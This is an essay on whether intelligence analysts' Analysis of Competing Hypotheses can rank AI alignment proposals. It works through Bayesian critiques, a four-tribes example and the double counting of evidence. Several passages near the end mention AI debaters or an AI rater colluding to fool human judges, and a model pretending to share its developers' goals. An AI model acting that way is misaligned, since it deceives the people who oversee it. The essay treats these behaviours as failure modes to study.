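# Scoring AI Alignment Proposals by the Evidence Against Them

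## How analysts rank explanations by the evidence against them

An alignment proposal is a plan for making an advanced AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. One such plan, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Another has researchers examine a model's internal computations for signs of deception before anyone uses it. Research groups have built programmes, or agendas, around plans like these. Most are meant for systems more capable than the ones researchers have tried them on.

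A funder choosing among several alignment proposals may learn little from the arguments in favour, because the supporters of each can give good ones. One suggestion is to list the evidence against each proposal and prefer the one with the least against it. Intelligence analysts compare rival explanations in a similar way, using a procedure called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Whether ACH carries over to alignment proposals is an open question. No published study appears to have applied the full method to them, so most of the relevant evidence is indirect.

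### Why arguments in favour are easy to find

Richards Heuer, a methodology specialist in the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, developed ACH in the mid-to-late 1970s. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues inside the agency between 1978 and 1986. The method is in the eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

Heuer was worried because he saw most analysts pick the answer that seemed most likely, check whether the available information supported it, and stop looking if it did. If it didn't, they dismissed the information as misleading or tried the next answer in the same way. Decision analysts call this satisficing, which means taking the first solution that seems good enough. The habit leaves plenty of room for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence for a view one already favours. Even a careful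 and honest analyst can make this mistake by relying on real evidence without asking whether it fits the other explanations just as well.

Evidence for an alignment proposal can also be consistent with the proposal failing. If a technique works on a small model, its supporters can reasonably count the result in its favour, but they would have seen the same result if the technique worked on small models and broke down on more capable ones. Heuer points out that anyone can easily draw up a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Hard evidence that clearly contradicts one is much rarer, and he thinks it matters more.

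Heuer's second reason for wanting a written procedure was that people cannot hold the whole comparison in their heads. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) cites research in which people found it difficult to handle four variables at once and nearly impossible to handle five. Heuer quotes a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin advised the chemist Joseph Priestley to write the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, strike out reasons of equal weight on either side, and see what remained. Heuer's procedure also puts the comparison on paper, but it gives more weight to evidence against an explanation than to evidence for it.

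### The eight steps

Heuer illustrates the method with a question from 1993. The United States had bombed the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence, and analysts wanted to know whether Iraq would retaliate. He made up the evidence and ratings for the example.

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. The example has three: Iraq will not retaliate, Iraq will sponsor some minor terrorist actions, or Iraq is planning a major terrorist attack, perhaps on a CIA installation. Heuer wants a group of people with different backgrounds to list every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges it, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and an analyst cannot choose an explanation that nobody wrote down. There is no correct number of hypotheses, though he suggests grouping them if there are more than seven.

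At this stage analysts also have to distinguish unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. A hypothesis is unproven if there is no evidence that it is right, and disproved if there is positive evidence that it is wrong. Only disproof is a reason to drop a hypothesis. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. The US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. But if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see no indications, so the report gave them little reason to rule out a test.

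In Step 2 the analyst lists the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Heuer defines "evidence" very broadly to include the analyst's own assumptions, and deductions about what another government wants or usually does, because these often drive the final judgment without being written down. This breadth is essential for alignment proposals, since many of the considerations are arguments about systems that do not exist yet. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they should and should not be seeing if it were true. The list also includes missing evidence. If the question is whether an adversary will attack, the preparations it has not made may matter more than the ones it has.

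Step 3 is the matrix, which Heuer considers perhaps the most important step and the one furthest from how people naturally think. The hypotheses go across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along the rows, taking one piece of evidence at a time and marking whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. Pluses and minuses will do as notation, with a double minus for a very strong contradiction. Heuer discusses three rows of the Iraqi matrix, which bear on the hypotheses as follows.

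| Evidence | Iraq does not retaliate | Minor terrorist actions | Major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein's public statement on retaliation | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| More frequent or longer Iraqi agent radio broadcasts | Less to be expected | More to be expected | More to be expected |
| An assumption that Heuer calls a linchpin | Double minus | Favoured | Favoured |

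Saddam might promise to hold back and then strike, or threaten to strike and then do nothing, so his statement fits all three hypotheses and doesn't help an analyst choose among them. An analyst who looked only at the first column would have counted it as support for "no retaliation", but the whole row shows that it doesn't favor any hypothesis. The broadcasts do help, because heavier radio traffic is more likely if Iraq is planning something. How well a piece of evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses is called its diagnosticity. Heuer's analogy is a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness the patient has.

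In Step 4 the analyst revises the matrix. They move rows without diagnostic value, such as Saddam's statement, to a separate list that records what they considered, and they add any factor that is influencing their thinking but is missing from the matrix. They may also need to reword or split hypotheses, and they should consider combining two if hardly any evidence distinguishes them. The three rows above, for example, don't distinguish a minor action from a major attack, so an analyst with only those rows would have to find more evidence or use the single hypothesis that Iraq will retaliate somehow.

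In Step 5, the analyst ranks the hypotheses by adding up the minuses in each column. This total is the hypothesis's inconsistency score. The hypothesis with the lowest score ranks first and is probably the most likely, and the one with the highest score is probably the least likely. If the analyst gives "no retaliation" one minus for the broadcasts and counts the double minus as two, that hypothesis scores three on these rows, while each of the other hypotheses scores zero.

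Pluses count for far less than minuses in this ranking, and some critics object that the score throws away supporting evidence. Heuer discounts pluses because evidence consistent with one hypothesis may also be consistent with others, so it can never prove that hypothesis, while a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. He took this principle from scientific method and admitted that it cannot apply fully to intuitive judgment. He also calls the ranking by minuses rough, since some evidence matters more than the rest and a plus or minus cannot show the degree of conflict. He therefore expects analysts to go back over the rows and weigh them. Analysts are not bound by the total, but Heuer thinks those who disagree with it have left something important out of the matrix and should add it.

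Step 6 is to test how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items. In the Iraqi case, the obvious one to test is the linchpin assumption. Without it, the score of "no retaliation" falls from three to one, and the ranking then depends on the radio broadcasts alone. The analyst would want to know whether the broadcasts could have increased for some other reason, or whether Iraq knew that someone was listening and staged the increase. Heuer thought that analysis often went wrong because nobody had challenged its key assumptions. It is hard to know which assumptions to question, and he saw it as an advantage of the matrix that analysts can identify them from it.

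In Step 7, the analyst reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and the reasons for rejecting the less likely ones. Heuer notes that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance, which leaves a 15 to 45 percent chance that a decision based on the most likely hypothesis will go wrong. A decision-maker may need a fallback plan for that case.

In step 8, the analyst writes down future signs that would change the conclusion. The analyst can then watch for these signs and, having recorded them, will find them harder to explain away if they appear.

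### How the method spread

Concern about the quality of reasoning at the CIA began before the failures that later made that concern famous. In his introduction to Heuer's book, Jack Davis recalls that Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's analysis from 1993 to 1996, spent weekends reading papers it had already issued. In about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers, MacEachin found no discernible argument for the judgments, and in another third he found flawed argument. He had standards of argument written into a new training course, which nearly all the directorate's managers and analysts took in 1996 and 1997.

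The attacks of September 2001 were followed in 2003 by the invasion of Iraq, before which US intelligence had wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Critics of the Iraq assessments complained that analysts had not tested alternative explanations of Saddam's behaviour, which ACH is meant to make them do. Pope and Jøsang report that by 2005 the CIA's school for analysts was running a monthly workshop on "alternative analysis", the family of techniques that includes ACH, and had added a unit on it to the basic programme for new analysts. In the same year, Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, described ACH as the most widely used technique of its kind, and software for filling in the matrix already existed. British intelligence organisations also came to teach the method.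 Part of its appeal was that a finished matrix records how the analyst reached the conclusion, and two people who disagree can find the cell where they differ. Researchers ran experiments on whether ACH also makes judgments more accurate or less biased.

### Likelihood, base rate and diagnosticity

Heuer allows the analyst to write a number in each cell instead of a plus or minus. The number is the analyst's estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which statisticians call the likelihood of the evidence under the hypothesis. The likelihood is easy to confuse with the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence, but the two can differ greatly. They are related through the base rate, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone considers that evidence.

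In a medical example from Pope and Jøsang, one person in a hundred has a disease. A test comes out positive for 99 percent of the people who have it and 2 percent of the people who do not. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 198 test positive. That makes 297 positive results, of which 99 are right, so a person with a positive test has a one in three chance of being ill. Someone who ignored the base rate might have guessed 98 percent.

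The two likelihoods are 0.99 and 0.02, and their ratio, about 50 to 1, measures the test's diagnosticity. If the ratio were 1, the result would be equally probable either way and useless to the doctor, which was the problem with Saddam's statement. Because diagnosticity depends on the ratio, evidence can be highly diagnostic without being very probable under the hypothesis it favours. In an invented case from Valtorta and colleagues, terrorists are choosing a target in the Iranian oil industry, and one item of evidence has a likelihood of 0.7 if the pipelines are the target and 0.01 if they are not. The ratio is 70, higher than for the medical test. The absence of that item is much weaker evidence against the pipelines, with a likelihood of 0.99 if they are not the target and 0.3 if they are, a ratio of only 3.3.

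People tend to overlook how likely the evidence would be if another explanation were true. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser of the MITRE Corporation, in which an analyst learns that a Middle Eastern country has krypton gas. Uranium enrichment could explain the gas, so the analyst infers a nuclear programme. But engineers also use krypton to check pipelines for leaks, so a country with an oil industry might well have it without a nuclear programme.

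Base rates are harder to find. A health department can count cases of a disease, but much of strategic intelligence concerns events that can happen only once. For these, Pope and Jøsang advise giving every hypothesis the same base rate, so that each of three hypotheses starts at one third. If the analyst has a reason to favour one from the start, that reason should go into the model as evidence, where others can see and dispute it. Alignment proposals have much the same problem, because nobody has a record of how often such plans succeed on the systems they are ultimately for.

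## What a count of contrary evidence measures

An ACH matrix may hold a dozen or more pieces of evidence, which the analyst combines by adding up the minuses. Bayes' rule, which gave the one-in-three answer in the medical example, can also be written as a sum, with a term for each piece of evidence. The analyst could trust the ranking if the minuses approximated those terms, but often they don't.

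### Bayes' rule as a sum

The rule is easiest to follow in odds. A 10 percent probability is odds of 1 to 9, and updating on a piece of evidence means multiplying the odds by its likelihood ratio. *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* (Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2024) describes a patient who has a 10 percent chance of a malignant tumour and sees two doctors. The senior doctor is right 19 times in 20, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19. The novice is right 4 times in 5, which gives a ratio of 4. If both report a tumour, and neither knew what the other had found, the odds become 76 to 9, a probability of about 89 percent.

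Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. For the patient, the sum in base-10 logarithms is −0.95 + 1.28 + 0.60 = 0.93. Evidence against a tumour would have a ratio below 1 and therefore a negative logarithm, and evidence that was equally probable either way would add zero. The sum is exact only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that someone who already knew whether the patient had a tumour could learn nothing about one doctor's report from the other's. With more than two hypotheses, the same sum works for any pair.

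An inconsistency score leaves out the prior odds, so a rare hypothesis and a common one start with the same score. It reduces each likelihood ratio against a hypothesis to a minus or a double minus, and evidence for the hypothesis adds nothing.

The cells of an ACH matrix may not contain likelihoods. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) points out that ACH leaves the meaning of "consistent" to the analyst. One analyst might rate how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Mandel and Tetlock suspect that most people do neither and simply judge how typical the evidence seems of the hypothesis. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still fill in the matrix differently.

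### Leaving out support

*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives a small example of the effect of ignoring positive ratings. An analyst rates how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or not applicable, and then adds up only the negative ratings. Hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and Hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so ACH ranks B first, although four of the five items are highly consistent with A and only one is at all consistent with B.

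Whether that ranking is wrong depends on what the ratings stand for. Suppose, for illustration, that the five ratings from 2 down to −2 stand for likelihoods of .90, .70, .50, .30 and .10. If the items are independent, the probability of all five is .066 under A and .026 under B, so the evidence favours A by 2.5 to 1. But if A's −2 stood for a likelihood of .01, the same evidence would favour B by 4 to 1. Heuer's claim that one contradiction can outweigh a long list of agreements is therefore correct when the contradicting evidence would be nearly impossible under the hypothesis. An analyst who uses the score applies the claim to every −2, including the many that stand for evidence that is merely unlikely.

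Scoring hypotheses with only negative numbers isn't a mistake in itself. A likelihood is never more than 1, so its logarithm is never more than zero, and an exact matrix would consist entirely of penalties. If the penalties are measured in halvings, a likelihood of .50 adds one halving, .25 adds two and .10 adds about 3.3. If the analyst also added a penalty for the base rate, the hypothesis with the smallest total would be the most probable. Support would still affect this ranking, because evidence that fits one hypothesis better than its rivals adds a smaller penalty to that hypothesis. ACH differs from the exact version because it gives no penalty for a middling fit. In the example from Mandel and colleagues, B gets no penalty for three neutral ratings, but at a likelihood of .50 each they should have added three halvings to its total.

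Support is hardest to separate from opposition when there are only two hypotheses and exactly one of them must be true. Their probabilities add up to one, so anything that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. The novice's report favours a tumour over good health by 4 to 1, so it also counts against good health by 4 to 1. An analyst who enters a minus under "healthy" has therefore counted the support for "tumour", even if the score never uses the plus in the other column. With four hypotheses, evidence against one supports the other three taken together, and the analyst has to compare likelihoods to see how the gain divides among them.

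### The appeal to Popper

Heuer took his preference for disproof from scientific method in general. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) quotes a 2016 book in which Randolph Pherson, Heuer's co-author on a later handbook, calls ACH an application of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper held that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Pherson concluded that one or a few items of compelling inconsistent data are enough to discard a hypothesis.

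Mandel and colleagues object that Popper was writing about universal claims. One black swan disproves "all swans are white", and no number of white swans can prove it. Intelligence hypotheses are mostly about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. A single observation can refute few of these outright, and observations can also raise their probability, sometimes close to certainty. Under Bayes' rule, evidence refutes a hypothesis only if its likelihood under that hypothesis is zero, which makes the posterior probability zero whatever the base rate. A likelihood of .10 makes a hypothesis less probable but does not eliminate it.

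Niemoczynski adds that Popper's logic does not support the ranking even where refutation is possible. The valid argument has the form "if the theory is true, we should observe this; we do not; so the theory is false", which does not show which of the surviving theories is most likely. ACH treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as probably true, but that hypothesis may simply not have been put through the relevant tests. This is a serious worry for scoring alignment proposals, because a proposal that nobody has examined closely will have few minuses in its column.

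His own example returns to Indian nuclear testing, with six invented items of evidence that include ambiguous seismic signals, construction at known test sites and an absence of radioactive isotopes. When he rates how well each hypothesis fits each item on a scale of 1 to 5, concealed testing gets 20 points, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. When he counts refutations instead, natural seismic activity comes first because it has the fewest, with two against three for each of the others. He chose the ratings himself, so the example shows only that the two methods can disagree. Both methods also rank natural seismic activity above no testing, which cannot be the right order of probability. If the signals were natural and India was not testing, then "no testing" is also true, so it must be at least as probable. Adding up points or refutations does not guarantee a ranking consistent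 with the rules of probability.

A better defence of Heuer's rule does not rely on Popper. A commenter on the web annotation service Hypothesis (2024) suggests that the rule guards against a mistake that worried Heuer, which is relying on evidence that fits the rival explanations about as well. People certainly make this mistake in ordinary argument, although the commenter adds that experiments on ACH do not seem to show it. But filling in the matrix row by row already prevents the mistake. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well adds the same amount to every column and cannot change the ranking, so the analyst does not need to discard the pluses.

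A stronger defence of the score is that no likelihood can exceed 1, so evidence can favour a hypothesis by 10 to 1 only if the evidence has a likelihood of .10 or less under the rival. Strong support for one hypothesis therefore always appears as a clear contradiction in a rival's column, where the score includes it. But the score misses moderate support, so this defence fails when there are many moderate items. A row with likelihoods of .75 and .50 hardly matters alone, but ten such rows would favour a hypothesis by more than 57 to 1 without a single minus in the matrix.

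Heuer's advice to look for disproof may also be sound even if the arithmetic is not, because a deliberate search for contrary evidence could offset confirmation bias. The commenter on Hypothesis has doubts about even this, recalling experiments by Mike Gorman with New Eleusis, a card game in which players try to work out a hidden rule. Teams that looked for confirmation early and disconfirmation late found the rule faster than teams that did only one or the other. This is weak evidence, since the commenter is citing small studies from memory. In any case, once the search is over, an analyst has no reason to ignore the supporting evidence it found.

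### Four tribes

Mandel and colleagues devised a problem whose right answer can be calculated and gave it to British intelligence analysts, some of whom used ACH. A person detained in a fictitious region called Zuma belongs to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the detainee had. They were to assume that a truth serum had made the detainee answer truthfully.

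The table gives the likelihood of each fact about the detainee. If the detainee lacks a trait, the likelihood is one minus the share of the tribe that has it.

| Fact about the detainee | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribe's share of the population (base rate) | .05 | .20 | .30 | .45 |
| Under 40 | .10 | .10 | .90 | .90 |
| Uses social media | .75 | .50 | .25 | .50 |
| Speaks Zebin | .50 | .75 | .50 | .25 |
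| Employed | .25 | .25 | .10 | .10 |
| Does not practise a religion | .10 | .10 | .90 | .90 |
| Not from a large family | .75 | .50 | .25 | .50 |
| Not educated to age 16 | .50 | .75 | .50 | .25 |
| Not of high social status | .25 | .25 | .10 | .10 |
| Speaks Zimban | .75 | .25 | .75 | .25 |
| No political affiliation | .25 | .75 | .25 | .75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | .75 | .50 | .60 | .40 |
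| Does not have fair skin | .75 | .50 | .60 | .40 |

A tribe's probability is the product of all the figures in its column, including the base rate, divided by the sum of these products for the four tribes. In using this method, Mandel and colleagues assumed that the traits are independent within each tribe, and acknowledged that the task did not require that assumption. The probabilities are .08 for Acanda, .15 for Bango, .46 for Conda and .31 for Dengo.

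An inconsistency score needs a rule for turning likelihoods into ratings. The rule used here was made up for this illustration, not taken from the study. A likelihood of .10 or less is rated −2, one between .10 and .50 is rated −1, and one of .50 or more is rated 0. The table below omits the minus signs.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all twelve facts | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
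| Probability, all twelve facts | .08 | .15 | .46 | .31 |
| Probability if base rates were equal | .36 | .16 | .33 | .15 |
| Score without employment and status | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Score without religion | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Probability without religion | .26 | .47 | .16 | .11 |

Three tribes tie for first place on the score, although one of them is more than five times as probable as another. Dengo comes last but is the second most likely. Dengo would be the least probable if all four tribes were the same size, so the score ranks it correctly on traits but leaves out that almost half the population is Dengo. Acanda is misplaced for the same reason. Its traits fit the detainee slightly better than any other tribe's, but only one person in twenty is Acanda.

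Acanda and Bango would tie even if their base rates were equal, although Acanda would then be more than twice as probable. That difference in probability comes entirely from clothing and skin colour, because their other differences cancel out. Each of those two facts has a likelihood of .75 for Acanda and .50 for Bango, so together they favour Acanda by 2.25 to 1, but neither likelihood is low enough for a minus. The same two facts also favour Conda over Dengo by 2.25 to 1, with likelihoods of .60 and .40. But .40 is below the cut-off, so Dengo gets two minuses from evidence exactly as strong as the evidence that gives Bango none.

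Step 4 of ACH, in which the analyst deletes rows that have no diagnostic value, adds another source of error. Mandel and colleagues found almost no guidance on how to identify such rows. According to the US government's manual, evidence that could support several or all of the hypotheses is unimportant for choosing among them, and an analyst might extend this to evidence that counts against them all. Employment and low status each get at least one minus for every tribe. Without them, the scores are 5, 5, 3 and 5, and Conda is alone in first place, which is correct. But both facts had diagnostic value, because each was two and a half times as likely for an Acanda or a Bango as for a Conda or a Dengo. The analyst would reach the right answer by deleting evidence that favored Acanda and Bango over Conda.

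The case also shows the harm in leaving "consistent" undefined. An Acanda has a .75 probability of using social media, the highest of any tribe. An analyst who instead rated the probability that a social media user is Acanda would get only about .09, because Acandas are so rare, and might enter a double minus against the tribe that the evidence supports most. The analyst would also count the base rate twelve times, once in every row. Britain's handbook avoids both errors by asking analysts how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

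### Counting the same evidence twice

The rows for age and religion are identical because, in each tribe, the share of people under 40 equals the share who do not practise a religion. Age and religion might be two separate facts about the detainee. Or the people in Zuma without a religion may be exactly the people under 40, in which case anyone who knew the detainee's age would learn nothing more from asking about religion. The figures given to the analysts fit either possibility.

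The choice between them changes the answer. If religion merely repeats age, the analyst should remove one of the two rows, and the probabilities become .26, .47, .16 and .11, making Bango the most probable tribe instead of Conda. Mandel and colleagues described Acanda and Conda as hostile tribes and the other two as friendly, so the probability that the detainee is hostile falls from 54 to 42 percent.

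Four other pairs of rows are also identical: social media and family size, Zebin and education, employment and status, and clothing and skin colour. If all five pairs were repetitions, removing one row from each would leave Conda and Dengo tied at .38. Bango takes the lead only if age and religion overlap. It keeps the lead if any one of the other pairs also overlaps, but loses it if they all do. An analyst who stopped looking for duplicates after finding one could end up further from the truth than one who never looked.

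Bayes' rule corrects for repeated evidence. The likelihood of two facts together is the likelihood of the first multiplied by the likelihood of the second given both the hypothesis and the first. If religion follows from age, the second likelihood is 1 for every tribe, so the religion row has no effect. The inconsistency score has no such correction. Suppose an analyst split the detainee's employment into "has an employer" and "draws a wage", which are nearly the same fact, and gave both rows the employment ratings. Conda's score would rise from 7 to 9 and Acanda's only from 7 to 8, although the analyst had learned nothing new.

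Merging rows can distort the score even if the facts are independent. An analyst might combine age and religion in one row, "under 40 and without a religion". The joint likelihood is .01 for Acanda and Bango and .81 for the other two tribes. The probabilities stay the same, because the calculation already multiplied the two likelihoods (.10 × .10 = .01 for Acanda and Bango). But Acanda and Bango now each receive one double minus instead of two, so the scores become 5, 5, 7 and 9, and Conda is no longer tied for first place.

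Merging can also create minuses. Social media use and a small family each have a likelihood of .50 for Bango and Dengo, so neither gets a minus, but merged into one row they have a joint likelihood of .25 and get one. More detailed evidence is always less probable than its parts, under every hypothesis, so a rule that penalises low likelihoods will penalise detail. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because the extra detail lowers both likelihoods. Without saying anything false, someone could defeat a hypothesis, or an alignment proposal, by writing the objections in finer pieces.

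Many cases fall between full repetition and full independence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a thunderstorm. Weather forecasts are right 80 percent of the time, and the friends pass them on imperfectly. Someone who initially thinks a storm is 50 percent likely should raise that to 68 percent after hearing from Alex. Jessie's agreement should raise it to 82 percent if the friends relied on different forecasts, but only to 76 percent if they heard the same one. Jessie's report still adds something when the forecast is shared, because two people are less likely than one to have misheard it. In that case, it carries a little over half the weight of Alex's on the logarithmic scale.

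Dependence can even strengthen the evidence. Pilditch and colleagues describe work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann on measuring devices of unknown reliability. If a device repeatedly gives the same positive result, the user becomes more confident that it is not producing noise, which makes the result more credible. Depending on how reliable the device seemed at first, repeated tests with it can provide stronger evidence than the same number of tests with different devices. An analyst who automatically excluded every related item would sometimes discard good evidence.

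### Repairs

Heuer already knew that a plain count was too crude. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he suggests adding one scale for the intrinsic importance of each item of evidence and another for how easily someone could have concealed or faked it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe programs that apply this idea by combining ratings of credibility, relevance and consistency into a numerical inconsistency score.

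Credibility weights can help with doubtful sources, but they would make no difference in the four tribes example, where every fact is certain. Relevance weights would change the result. Age and religion discriminate the most, by 9 to 1 each, so an analyst might reasonably give them double weight. The scores become 11, 11, 7 and 9, which puts Conda first and Dengo second, as the full calculation does. This is partly luck, because the weighted scores would be the same if the four tribes were equally large, and then Acanda should come first. Weights also leave out moderate support, and giving high weights to two rows that repeat each other makes double counting worse. An analyst who is free to choose the weights also has considerable control over the ranking.

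Replacing the ratings with likelihoods solves more of the problem. The analysis then takes account of the base rates, the strength of each piece of evidence and the evidence in favor of each hypothesis, and splitting or merging independent facts no longer changes the result. But somebody has to supply the numbers, and the four-tribe case needs 48 likelihoods and four base rates. For an event without precedent, most of these would be guesses. Pope and Jøsang advise giving every hypothesis the same base rate when nobody knows the real ones. Doing that in the four-tribe case would have put Acanda, the rarest tribe, in first place, which shows how much the ranking can depend on the base rates.

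When hypotheses score close together, the analyst needs fairly precise numbers, even if all the evidence is independent, because small errors add up over twelve rows. If the analyst writes each likelihood and base rate as a penalty in halvings and rounds it to the nearest whole number, Dengo comes first with 17 and the other three tie at 18. Rounding to the nearest half gives the correct order, with Conda at 18, Dengo at 19.5, Bango at 21 and Acanda at 22. Rounding would matter much less in a matrix where one hypothesis leads by a wide margin.

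Likelihood ratios account for dependence between pieces of evidence only if the analyst also records which facts affect which. A Bayesian network records this in a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it and a table giving each variable's probability for every combination of the variables that point to it. Strittmatter and colleagues use one for a case in which one doctor reads the other's report before examining the patient. They add an arrow from the first report to the second, so the second doctor's table gives the chance of a positive report for each combination of the patient's true condition and the colleague's finding. If a senior doctor reported a tumour and a novice copied that report, the probability of a tumour would stay at the 68 percent that the senior's report alone justifies, whereas if the novice ignored the report and still found a tumour, the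 probability would reach 89 percent. Real cases lie in between, and Strittmatter and colleagues expect the probability to fall further below 89 percent when a novice reads a senior's report than when a senior reads a novice's.

Missing arrows in the diagram stand for independence, so the analyst needs fewer probabilities. Describing every possible dependence among twelve yes-or-no traits would take 4,095 probabilities for each tribe. If the only link is that age affects religion, 13 are enough, one more than with full independence. The analyst may not even need to know that extra number precisely. Conda stays ahead of Bango as long as religion, once age is known, still favours Conda by more than about 2.9 to 1. The ratio is 9 if the two facts are independent and 1 if one repeats the other, so the analyst only has to judge whether it is above 2.9.

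Pilditch and colleagues consider these networks the best tool available for handling dependence, but they also describe where the networks fail. In another version of the thunderstorm example, Alex and Jessie talk to a third friend, Danny, and the person deciding whether to expect a storm hears only Danny's prediction. It should matter whether Alex and Jessie had heard the same forecast, but with the numbers Pilditch and colleagues chose, the network gives the same answer either way. The modeller has to supply the figures for how often Danny predicts a storm after hearing from the other two. To make those figures reflect the shared forecast, the modeller must already know how much it should matter, which was the original question. Much expert opinion is passed on like this, by one person who has talked to others who have talked to each other, and usually nobody knows the whole chain.

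Grouping rows by common cause needs no probabilities. The analyst asks why each item is there, groups the items that have the same origin, and scores each group once. This prevents the worst double counting, and another person can easily check the groups. But it treats partial dependence as full repetition. In the thunderstorm example with a shared forecast, scoring the two reports once would leave the probability at 68 percent. Counting both in full would give 82 percent, which is closer to the correct 76. Grouping is better for near-duplicates, such as an employer and a wage, or two objections to an alignment proposal that rest on the same assumption. If the items share a cause but each also contains something new, the analyst can score them both as a group and separately, and see whether the same hypothesis comes first each time.

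## Why research plans are not rival hypotheses

The detainee in the four-tribes problem belonged to exactly one tribe, so evidence against one tribe supported the others. ACH depends on hypotheses that exclude one another, but alignment proposals can be true together or false together. Debate and interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) could both work, both fail, or work only in combination, so evidence against debate doesn't support interpretability.

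### Every plan could fail

The chances of success of four research plans can add up to anything from zero to four, whereas the probabilities of four rival hypotheses add up to one. Ranking plans by inconsistency score puts some plan first even if every plan is hopeless.

An analyst could restore exclusive hypotheses by listing combinations of outcomes. Two plans give four: both work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither works. Seven plans give 128, which is too many for a matrix. Giving each plan its own matrix with two columns, "works" and "fails", is more practical. But the analyst can compare the results only as probabilities, which need a base rate for each plan. The minuses are not comparable, because the matrices have different rows. "The two debaters might collude to fool the judge" is a serious objection to debate but does not apply to a plan that uses one AI system.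 If most objections apply to only one plan each, the analyst has little to compare across a row in a shared matrix, and the column totals only count the objections raised against each plan.

### Most objections are predictions

Heuer defines evidence broadly enough that an analyst can enter objections to a plan in the matrix. But an objection to an alignment proposal usually describes something that has not happened and may never, unlike a radio broadcast, which has already happened when the analyst enters it.

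Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define a failure mode as a condition under which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One failure mode of debate is that AI systems become so capable that human judges can no longer follow the arguments. Dung and Mai compare the judges to gorillas, who could not judge a debate between humans, whatever its format. The worry is reasonable, but it is uncertain both whether systems will become that capable and whether debate would then fail. If the first has a probability of 40 percent and the second 50 percent, the objection lowers debate's chance of success by 20 percentage points. An objection that would certainly make the plan fail, but has only a 5 percent chance of arising, lowers it by 5 points. Both objections would get the same minus. A plan with seven independent objections, each with a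 5 percent chance of making it fail, would still have a 70 percent chance of avoiding them all, while a plan with a single objection that has a 60 percent chance of making it fail would have only a 40 percent chance.

Some objections are observations. Researchers took language models that had already gone through standard alignment training and trained them further on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas, which the standard training had not prevented. Predictions can also become observations. Researchers suggested years ago that a capable model might pretend to share its developers' goals, and Dung and Mai cite tentative experimental evidence of this from 2024.

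Even then, people may not agree on what an observation shows. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on how the field might settle its disputes, contrasts alignment with physics. Classical and quantum mechanics predicted different results for experiments that physicists could run, so physicists could use the results to decide between them. Alignment agendas may differ only in their predictions about systems more capable than any that exist, and developers may have to get the first such system right. Researchers at the optimistic end of the field think success on weaker systems is good evidence of success on stronger ones, while those at the pessimistic end think it is no evidence. Both groups could agree that a technique worked on a small model and still rate that row differently.

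### Researchers can repair a plan

A research team can change its plan in response to a good objection, whereas Iraq's intentions in 1993 did not change when an analyst found a problem with a hypothesis about them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. People cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own abilities, so developers can have an AI system rate the answers instead, guided by written principles. But the system that writes the answers might then collude with the system that rates them, which was impossible when humans did the rating. This change weakens one objection and adds another, so the number of objections can go up even if the plan has improved.

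Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses objections to design plans. He invents a story in which the best available techniques fail to prevent a disaster, reduces the story to its essentials, designs an algorithm that would prevent that disaster, and then looks for another story. A plan that has been through ten rounds has at least ten objections on record, so simply counting objections would rank it below a plan that nobody has tried to break.

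Supporters can also abuse revision by answering each objection with a vaguer plan. An analyst can guard against this by scoring a dated, written version of the plan and giving each revision its own column that accounts for the drawbacks and new risks it brings.

### A low count may mean little scrutiny

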